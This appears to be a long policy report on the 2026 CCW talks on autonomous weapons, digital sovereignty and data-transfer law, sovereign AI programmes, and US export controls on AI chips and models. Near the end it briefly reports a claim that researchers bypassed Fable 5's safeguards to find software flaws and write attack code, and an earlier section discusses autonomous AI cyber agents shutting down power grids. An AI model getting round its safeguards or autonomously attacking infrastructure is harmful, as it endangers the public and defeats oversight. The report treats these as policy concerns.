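The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The Turkish broadcaster Anews reports that the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the CCW.

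Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She conceded that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC said it regretted the missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, criticised the "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International accused states of putting the problem off for another two years.

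The mandate goes further than the previous one, which asked only for elements of an instrument. Russia had wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, but the group now has to produce something. However, the opponents of a binding protocol conceded nothing on legal force. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of them can refuse such a protocol in 2028, as they did in 2026.

### The General Assembly and a treaty outside the CCW

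The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons do not bind states. In December 2024, 166 states voted for one, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The United States supported that resolution but voted against the next year's. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. That vote took place in the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December.

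Support for any particular treaty is weaker than these majorities suggest. By September, fewer than half as many states had said they were ready to negotiate on the expert group's text, and voting for a resolution commits a government to little.

The states that want a treaty could negotiate it among themselves. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, campaigners suggested this after the previous Review Conference, in 2021, when they called the CCW a dead end. Willing states would agree first and then pressure the others. The precedent is the treaty on anti-personnel mines. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only on partial limits, so Canada invited interested governments to Ottawa, and 122 states signed a complete ban there in December 1997.

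States did much the same with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* reproduces the request that Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Sweden and the Holy See made to the CCW in 2006. When the request failed, Norway began separate talks, which produced a ban in 2008. Four of those six sponsors were also among the seven in November 2026.

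China, Russia and the United States never joined the mine treaty, though it made mines much less acceptable. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recently withdrew from it because they feared a Russian attack. Autonomous weapons are a harder case than mines because the major powers expect to depend on them. South Africa wants binding negotiations but opposes moving them to another forum because it thinks separate forums would deepen divisions. A treaty without the main producers would not restrict their arsenals, but it would bind any member that makes and exports armed drones.

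Panama mentioned Article 8 of the convention as a possible route, since it lets a majority of the parties have a conference called on a new protocol. The 70 supporters would be enough to do this, but they might still be unable to adopt anything over Russian or American objections because the parties customarily decide by consensus.

### An AI agent with no physical weapon

If an army's AI agent enters the enemy's power grid, picks out substations and shuts them down without further orders, it has identified and selected its targets and, in ordinary language, engaged them. But its status as an autonomous weapon under the CCW text depends on whether it contains a weapon.

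Some legal scholars count software as a weapon if it damages computer systems or harms people. On that view, an agent that carries code written to burn out transformers would qualify, but one that only copies files would not. The convention's history is evidence against that view. Its five protocols cover physical things such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), China, Israel, Russia and the United States also insisted on keeping the word "lethal", although most states wanted to delete it. An agent that switches off computers is not directly lethal, even if a patient later dies because a hospital has lost power.

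The Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons in force in 2021 explicitly excluded autonomous systems for cyberspace operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). The 2023 revision kept that exclusion.

Including them would also be awkward because the CCW definition depends on capability and, as with norm (i), could then cover ordinary commercial models, which the delegations can hardly have intended. More plausibly, an agent that steers armed drones is part of an autonomous weapon, while an agent that works only through networks is probably not. Humanitarian law would still apply to the network agent during a war, so an army could not lawfully use it to attack a hospital's computers. In peacetime that law would not apply, and the victim would have to rely on the rules on force, intervention and sovereignty.

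In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Dubber and Lazar argue that autonomous AI cyber weapons are technically feasible and could cause a catastrophe, and that rivalry between states and the nature of cyberspace make them especially dangerous. They propose political measures, AI systems for defence, and what they call analogue resilience, the ability to keep essential services running without networked computers. AISI's tests on unmonitored networks have since made their claim of feasibility more convincing, and the manual repairs after the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies showed the value of analogue resilience. But the negotiations in Geneva are unlikely to produce the political measures, because those talks concern a different kind of weapon.

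### Limits on weapons and the spread of software

A treaty based on the September elements would govern how armies use autonomous weapons but do little about who can obtain them. Armenia regretted that the text did not mention the transfer of military technology with autonomous functions, or the risk of its diversion to other users, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ICRC had warned that armed groups, criminals and terrorists might acquire autonomous weapons that target people. Türkiye, which exports armed drones, insisted that nothing in the text affects legitimate research and industry or requires anyone to share source code or training data.

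States could add a rule on transfer. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids its parties to transfer such weapons to any state or non-state entity. A similar clause would stop a party from selling banned autonomous weapons to a militia, though it would not cover the software inside them. It might still be the most useful contribution this process could make to limiting proliferation.

Most of that software is civilian. A program that counts cattle from a farmer's drone works much like one that finds trucks from a military drone. Joseph Redmon, who created the widely used open-source object-detection program YOLO, said in 2020 that he had given up computer vision research, partly because of its military uses, but other people could go on using and improving YOLO. A treaty that prohibited such programs because an army might use them would also prohibit much of ordinary robotics,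 and no government in Geneva has proposed that.

The same limit applies to open-weight language models. An army that downloads one and uses it to choose targets would have to follow the treaty if its government had joined. The company that published the model would have no duty under the treaty, and a militia could ignore it.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and terms of use

Without a binding rule, a software company's terms of use can be the only explicit ban on a military use of AI. In early 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, pressed Anthropic to relax the terms for its model Claude. Varella, whose organisation campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, reports that those terms banned its use for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that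 the most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons. Anthropic refused to change the terms, and the government designated it a "supply chain risk".

A few hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. According to the wording Varella quotes, OpenAI's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That limit therefore depends on what those rules require. International law does not specifically require human control, and American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Pentagon does require appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it can rewrite its own policy. If it loosened that policy, OpenAI's contract, as quoted, would immediately allow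 more, whereas Anthropic's terms would have remained in place.

The government can reasonably object to a company deciding which lawful operations the army may carry out, because an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights and a supplier's executives do not. Varella cites five scholars who argue from the other direction that companies cannot be the final check on unreasonable government demands. Both objections support setting the limit by law.

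The terms restricted the government only to the extent that it could not get Anthropic's consent to the uses it wanted. But it could punish the company and turn to a competitor within the same day. According to Varella, American forces also kept using Claude in the war on Iran while the department prepared to phase it out. An army that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not need a supplier's continuing cooperation.

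## Digital sovereignty: control over data, infrastructure and models

Many governments want their hospitals, tax offices and schools to be independent of foreign suppliers. This aim is usually called digital sovereignty, a state's claim to control the data, infrastructure and technology it depends on. It is separate from the legal dispute over hacking, because a country can depend heavily on a foreign cloud company that has never hacked anyone.

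### Three claims under one name

One form of digital sovereignty is authority over data about a country's own people. China treats such data as a matter of national security and territorial control, and Russia promises in its Information Security Doctrine to protect the country's "information sovereignty", as Kurosaki notes. Keeping data at home also makes it easier for these governments' police and security services to obtain. The European Union appeals to individual rights and wants Europeans to keep their privacy when a company copies their data to another continent. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store payment records only in India, where it can supervise them. The African Union's Malabo Convention, in force since 2023, generally bars transfers of personal data outside the Union unless the receiving country protects it adequately.

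Governments also want cloud services and chips that are free from foreign control. The EU says this most explicitly. The European Parliament's November research briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), quotes an official definition of digital sovereignty as strategic independence "while remaining open and connected to global networks". Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) quotes Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch member of the parliament, warning that "someone else can switch it off". In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court. Russia lost many Western suppliers after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and China develops its own chips partly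 because American export controls deny it the best ones.

A third claim is that states should be able to build their own AI. India wants models that work in its many languages, and the African Union's 2024 AI strategy calls for African datasets and computing capacity. Defence ministries also do not want a foreign company to decide whether their software keeps working.

A government can achieve one of these aims without the others. Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud is meant to keep sensitive government data within the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates it with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS.

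### Laws on where data may go

Russia's Federal Law No. 242-FZ, in force since 2015, requires anyone who collects personal data from Russian citizens to store it in databases in Russia, a rule known as data localisation. Russia blocked the professional network LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying. An amendment in force since July 2025 forbids companies to use foreign databases when they collect the data, although they may still transfer it abroad afterwards under separate rules.

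China's localisation rule is narrower. Under the 2017 Cybersecurity Law, operators of critical infrastructure must store personal and "important" data in mainland China and pass an official security assessment before sending it abroad. Ordinary companies have had lighter duties since 2024. A company that sends non-sensitive information about fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a year generally needs no approval, while one that sends information about more than a million people must pass the assessment. The 2021 Data Security Law also forbids giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese government's permission.

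The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not require companies to store data in Europe. It allows personal data to leave on any of these grounds:

- The European Commission has found that the destination protects personal data adequately, which lawyers call an adequacy decision.
- The sender uses approved safeguards, such as standard contract clauses that bind the recipient.
- A narrow exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

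Kurosaki treats the Russian, Chinese and European laws as resting on a similar claim over territorial data. The comparison fits the EU less well, because its rules depend on how the destination treats the data and would in principle allow all of it to be transferred abroad.

The United States long criticised other countries' restrictions on data, but since April 2025 it has limited bulk transfers of sensitive data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The Justice Department's rule covers six kinds of data above set quantities, such as genome data on more than 100 Americans, location data from more than 1,000 devices or health data on more than 10,000 people. The rule applies even if names have been removed. American companies may not sell such data to buyers in those countries or under their control. They may hire suppliers or staff with ties to the six countries only if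 they follow security requirements, and may not hire them at all for work that involves access to genome data. Companies do not have to keep data in the United States, and may generally send it to other countries if the recipient agrees not to resell it to the six.

### An American order for European records

Suppose a German hospital stores its records with an American cloud provider in a data centre in Frankfurt. American prosecutors investigating a fraud obtain a warrant for some of the records and serve it on the provider at its headquarters in the United States.

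Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, an American provider must disclose data in its "possession, custody or control" wherever it keeps that data, as Lawfare explains. Moving a hospital's records from Virginia to Frankfurt therefore doesn't exempt them from disclosure if an American company still controls them. Congress passed the law while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's refusal to hand over emails stored in Ireland.

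European law, by contrast, limits when providers can comply with foreign orders for data. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, according to National Law Review's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Requests from Third Country Authorities* (2024). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, confirmed this reading in final guidelines in June 2025. Without such an agreement, a provider may still disclose data lawfully if it passes a two-step test mentioned in Cooley's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 of the GDPR*. The provider needs a legal basis for disclosing the data and a separate ground for sending it outside Europe, and a foreign warrant alone seldom supplies either.

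An American court can punish the provider for contempt if it refuses the warrant, and a European regulator can fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it complies. The CLOUD Act gives providers a special right to ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only when the foreign country has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, which Germany does not. A judge may still weigh German interests under older principles of respect for foreign law, but need not defer to them.

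The prosecutors could avoid the conflict by asking the German authorities to obtain the records under existing assistance treaties, but that route is slow. According to Lawfare, the US Justice Department and Europol, the EU's police agency, agree that it cannot handle the number of requests promptly.

Encryption is a partial solution, because a provider that does not hold the keys can only hand over unreadable files. But if the hospital wants the provider to run an AI model on its records, the provider's machines normally have to decrypt them. American companies also offer "sovereign" clouds that keep data and staff in Europe. In 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft's French legal director whether he could guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but that it had not happened.

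European governments are poorly placed to object to cross-border orders in general. Belgium and several other EU countries give prosecutors similar powers, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The EU's e-evidence regulation lets a prosecutor in one EU country order a provider serving the EU market to hand over data, wherever the data is stored. It applies from August 2026 (van der Wolk and Alam, 2026, *How New E-Evidence Rules Will Affect EU-US Data Transfers*). The stronger European complaint is that an American warrant bypasses the European courts and regulators that would otherwise check it.

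### The unfinished agreement and the Privacy Framework

A CLOUD Act agreement would resolve much of the hospital's problem. It lets each side's authorities send orders directly to the other side's providers and removes the laws that would stop those providers from responding, in return for safeguards on human rights and privacy. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024, according to Lawfare. Formal talks between the United States and the EU began in September 2019 (CSIS, *The CLOUD Act and Transatlantic Trust*), paused for several years while the EU finished its e-evidence law, and then resumed. Political disputes froze them again in 2026, according to DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), which also describes missed deadlines for e-evidence inside the EU.

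The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in force since 2023, covers commercial transfers of personal data. An American company promises to follow the framework's privacy principles, and European businesses may then send it personal data under the Commission's adequacy decision. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces those promises. The Data Protection Review Court can review complaints from Europeans who suspect unlawful surveillance by American intelligence. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026.

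The framework helps the hospital's provider process records on its own servers in the United States. It does not cover sending records directly to a prosecutor, and a provider that first sends them to its American headquarters still needs a legal basis for disclosing them to the prosecutor. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) acknowledges that the framework does not remove concerns about depending on foreign providers.

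The future of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework is uncertain. The EU's top court struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, in cases brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The General Court, one level below, upheld the current framework in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), but Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought that case, has appealed.

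On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. The EU's adequacy decision had relied on their independence. Mondaq's *Adekvansbeslutet för dataöverföringar mellan EU och USA utmanas* explains that the General Court assessed American protection as of 2023, when the Commission adopted the decision, so the court's judgment does not cover the new objection. On 31 July the EDPB asked the Commission to examine the matter, according to Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

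American and European officials said in November that they saw no threat to the Data Privacy Framework. They argued that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and that most complaints never reach it (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). That is a good practical argument, but European courts have twice given more weight to legal guarantees than to how often people needed them. As of 19 November, the framework remained in force, Latombe's appeal was pending, and Schrems was preparing a new challenge.

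### Trade agreements

Many trade agreements discourage restrictions on data. The CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific countries and Britain, requires governments to let companies transfer data across borders and bars governments from making local storage a condition of doing business. A government may depart from these rules for a legitimate public purpose if its measure is not a disguised trade barrier and goes no further than necessary. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has no such exception to its ban on local-storage rules, although some general exceptions apply.

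China belongs to another pact, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which contains similar commitments but lets each government decide whether a restriction is necessary. Other members cannot challenge a measure that a government considers essential to its security, so China could join without giving up data localisation. The EU accepts clauses on free data flows, for example with Japan, as long as they leave its privacy rules intact. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for binding rules on data flows at the World Trade Organization (WTO), saying it needed room to regulate technology companies. The text that WTO negotiators completed in July 2024 has no general rule on data flows.

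Some of these agreements contain a clause that could matter for AI safety. The North American agreement generally prevents governments from demanding a program's source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of import or sale, but it allows regulators to ask for them in a specific investigation. A government that required every foreign AI model to be inspected before sale might breach this clause, though it is unclear whether model weights count as source code.

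Privacy law might apply to model weights more directly. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because users can sometimes extract that data from it. The EU's data transfer rules could then apply when a company sends such a model abroad. But a developer could fully comply with those rules by removing the personal data, and the model might still be able to break into a power company's computer systems.

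### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed this law on 3 June 2026 to reduce dependence on foreign providers and triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. According to the Commission, EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered, and three foreign companies hold more than 70 per cent.

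Nearly every cloud provider that serves public bodies would have to meet the lowest of four "Union assurance levels". Member states would assess which activities need a higher one. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes the main requirements:

- Level 1: the provider keeps its infrastructure and customer data in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that it does not have to report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government.
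- Level 2: the staff who run the service are also in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider must prevent foreign access to customer data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions.
- Level 3: EU owners control the provider, unless it comes from a country that the Commission has approved.
- Level 4: no foreign owner is allowed, even from an approved country, and no foreign state or company may control how the provider's software develops.

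For the German hospital, only level 3 or above would largely remove the conflict, because a European provider with no business in the United States is normally outside the CLOUD Act's reach. At level 2, an American provider could promise to resist a warrant but would still be bound by American law. The United States might also struggle to qualify as an approved country at level 3, because approved countries must not be able to force providers to disrupt their services, and American sanctions can force them to.

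A study by the think tank ECIPE put the cost at €115 billion over ten years, against the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. A trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for the study. Its estimates range from €35.6 billion to €233 billion depending on how widely governments apply the strict levels, and it assigns no value to security or resilience, as the Greek technology site InfoCom points out. Even so, its main point seems sound: rewriting and moving software accounts for 69 per cent of the central estimate, and customers would have to do that work even if a suitable European data centre already existed.

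The act cannot become law until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. On 11 November the parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report, which is not the parliament's final position. They want private companies in critical sectors such as energy, banking and health to assess whether particular activities need levels 2 to 4, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*.

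Even a level 4 service would probably run on foreign chips. The EU makes less than 10 per cent of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026).

The proposal also does little to limit dangerous capabilities, because it mainly concerns who controls the computers. It would require public bodies to encourage the use of open-source components in cloud and AI systems, which may increase demand for open-weight models.

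### What national AI programmes buy

In January 2026 CNAS counted nearly 130 government-backed projects to build national AI capacity, in more than 50 countries. By the end of June the count had reached 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). CNAS counts only projects with material public investment and excludes the United States and China. India had the most projects, with 11.

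Computing accounts for 59 per cent of the projects, including data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give researchers access to chips. Models account for 32 per cent and data for 9 per cent. The money is far more concentrated than the projects, with the ten largest spenders accounting for about 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These investment totals combine announced plans with money already spent, so they are a better measure of ambition than of working capacity.

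The projects only partly reduce dependence. More than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS rightly concludes that a national data centre replaces dependence on an American cloud with dependence on other American technology. But the new dependence is less immediate, because a cloud company can close an account in an afternoon, while a country that owns its chips can keep using them for years after the seller stops deliveries.

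Countries can be more independent in models, but they have to accept less capable ones. Most adapt a foreign open-weight model to local languages and needs. Of 25 projects that name their base model, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. Meta cannot take back the copies these governments already have, but it can stop releasing better models.

By June, 21 projects were training their own models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. CNAS judges all of these models to be far behind the best. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while China's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. They can still be useful, though. For example, the canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's models.

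### The case for wide access

The argument from fairness starts with the concentration of AI. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power for the most advanced AI, so a few companies and two governments can decide what everyone else may use. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) warns that leaders who are slow to adopt AI will lose influence abroad and at home. According to CNAS (2026), many countries build their own systems in case Washington restricts access or uses their dependence as leverage. The suspension of foreign access to US models later that year gave them a concrete reason to do so.

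The security argument is that criminals also attack hospitals in countries with no AI industry, and a restriction meant to prevent harm could increase it if attackers can use a capable model and defenders cannot. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents is the best example so far of a defender benefiting from a model that no supplier could withdraw.

These arguments are stronger for reliable access than for a separate programme in every country. Two-thirds of the world's countries have no project in the index, and many others have only a small one. The University of Cape Town's shared computing centre has a grant of about $4.2 million and aims to serve about 100 users in its first year, while Abu Dhabi's cloud cost $3.54 billion. Buying chips also does not fix a hospital's outdated software or provide the specialists needed to use a model well. Countries such as Kiribati might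 gain more from guaranteed access to a strong model and help running it.

Elham Tabassi similarly warns in *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) that national programmes can become protectionist or duplicate one another's spending, and suggests that countries share the work through alliances instead. But a guarantee of access is only as reliable as the supplier's willingness to honour it in a dispute.

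### More places from which capabilities can spread

The opposing argument is that each national programme adds another place from which a dangerous capability can spread. Each programme creates another group of people who can train models, another set of weights that could be stolen, and another government that may publish its model out of principle or for prestige. Some of these governments have no institute able to test a model before it is released, and a careless release cannot be undone.

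South Korea's A.X K1 was built to reduce reliance on foreign models, but it is available to every other country and to criminals. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained the 519-billion-parameter model from scratch, with government support, in about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. The consortium then published the weights under a licence that allows anyone to use, alter and redistribute them.

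However, a release increases the danger only if the model can do something harmful that freely available models cannot. CNAS found that home-built models lag far behind, which suggests that few, if any, can today. A government that adapts Llama to its own language adds even less danger. For now, the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, such as Z.ai, probably contribute much more to the spread of dangerous capabilities than the national programmes do.

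The argument is stronger for computing power. A government with several thousand modern chips can download a leading open-weight model and improve it through post-training, instead of training one from scratch. Z.ai says post-training produced all of GLM-5.3's gains. The owner of a national data centre built for translation and medical research could also use it to post-train a model for cyberattacks, and would have no international duty to tell anyone.

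Testing models before release would therefore target the risk more precisely than discouraging national programmes. A Swiss translation model would pass easily, while an improved version of GLM-5.3 might not. But a government that started its programme because it distrusted the United States and China is unlikely to let either decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

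## Export controls on chips and models

Many national AI programmes rely on American chips, so the United States can restrict those programmes without negotiating with anyone. It does this through export controls, which are national laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. In June 2026 it also used these controls against two of Anthropic's AI models, and customers in every country lost access to them.

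### Items, destinations, users and uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on:

- The item: BIS keeps a numbered list, in which the most powerful AI chips come under entry 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090.
- The destination: a chip that needs no licence for Germany may need one for Vietnam.
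- The end user: BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that sellers may not supply without a licence.
- The end use: even an unlisted item can need a licence if the seller knows it will help to build, say, a missile.

BIS measures AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, well above the 4,800 at which the strictest category starts.

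American rules also apply to goods after they leave the country. A company in Dubai that resells an American chip to China needs a licence, just as the original exporter would. Under the foreign direct product rule, goods made entirely outside the United States can also need a licence if the maker used certain American technology or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. In October 2023, BIS listed 13 entities, made up of two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, foundries, which make chips for other companies, then needed a licence to deliver chips to those developers. A Taiwanese foundry complies because it can't replace its American equipment.

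A listed company may try to buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. BIS (2023) said it wanted to restrict China's access to technology that could modernise its armed forces. Nvidia designed a slower chip to fit each set of limits, first the H800 and then the H20.

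These rules left a gap, because a buyer in a third country could import chips lawfully and then pass them on. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. It divided other countries into three tiers:

- 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits.
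- About 120 countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, each had a quota of roughly 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained largely cut off.

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards a country's quota. Data-centre companies could also import more if BIS approved their security.

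The rule created entry 4E091, the first export control on model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take 10,000 H100s more than nine months at 40 per cent of their top speed. Kurosaki notes that BIS would deny licences by default for most destinations. But the entry applied only to closed models. A company needed a licence to copy its private weights to a data centre in Brazil, but could post the same file online for anyone there to download. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better one.

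BIS made the exception for open-weight models because it judged that, at the time, their benefits outweighed their risks. That was defensible in January 2025, when BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. But the exception had no upper limit, so it would also have applied to an open-weight model that could break into a hardened network.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the duties were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule had "stifled American innovation" (Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*), burdened companies and insulted dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. Chip companies and allied governments had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The allies' objections had some merit, because the rule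 put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the second tier, although goods move freely between them and the ten in the first. The claim about innovation is weaker, since the rule limited where companies could sell chips and did not restrict domestic research.

BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to issue one. Until then, companies did not know which parts of the old rule still counted as official guidance.

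### Sales to China in 2026

Policy on direct sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration required a licence even for the H20. That summer it began to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much faster H200.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into law in January. For chips up to roughly the level of the H200, BIS now judges each licence application for China individually instead of presuming it should refuse. According to the draft published by the Federal Register, the seller must show that exports will not reduce supply to American customers. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese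 recipient must also screen its customers to prevent prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely.

The volume cap protects American buyers and limits how fast China's computing capacity can grow, but it does not control what a buyer does with the chips. American officials would depend on the Chinese company's own checks to find out how the chips are used.

### Renting chips in a third country

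Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres abroad, because BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity without sending the customer any chip, software or technology was not an export. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would have given it explicit authority over remote access (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

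A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of 19 November 2026, made without new legislation, requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop such companies from using third countries to evade existing restrictions. It also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale takes the disclosure as a sign of disagreement within the government.

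The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a rental below the limit can't train a leading model from scratch. It could still be enough to adapt an open-weight model for attacks or to run many copies of one.

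Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents out 2,000 H100s, and a Chinese company wants to use half of them. The exporter must find out who owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre won't disclose this, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the Chinese company appears only after the chips have arrived, the data centre itself needs authorisation. A data centre that already served such customers above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days or risk losing future shipments. The rule counts linked data centres together, but a Chinese company could apparently stay below the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators.

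BIS also added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the roughly 40 countries to which exporting advanced chips requires a licence, citing the risk of diversion to China. Chips for American-owned facilities in these five countries are exempt if the companies report them. The United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies. Shortly before, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

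The November rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). BIS did not replace that control with another general one on models, though the data-centre rule indirectly covers some models. The computing limit also applies to a customer from another country that uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one.

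### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department restricted two specific models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five months before it removed the listing for model weights. Anthropic released both in the second week of June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations.

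On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS can use such a letter to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for something it might otherwise export freely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. That included foreigners living in the United States without permanent residency and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

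Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for all its customers. Its other models stayed available.

Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order letting companies volunteer their most advanced models for up to a month of government vetting before release. In their Carnegie Europe paper *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak reasonably concluded that a government can abruptly change who has access to a model, regardless of the developer's safety policy.

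### The evidence behind the order

The letter did not explain the security concern. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company had told officials that researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much less serious problem. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read a specific program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass.

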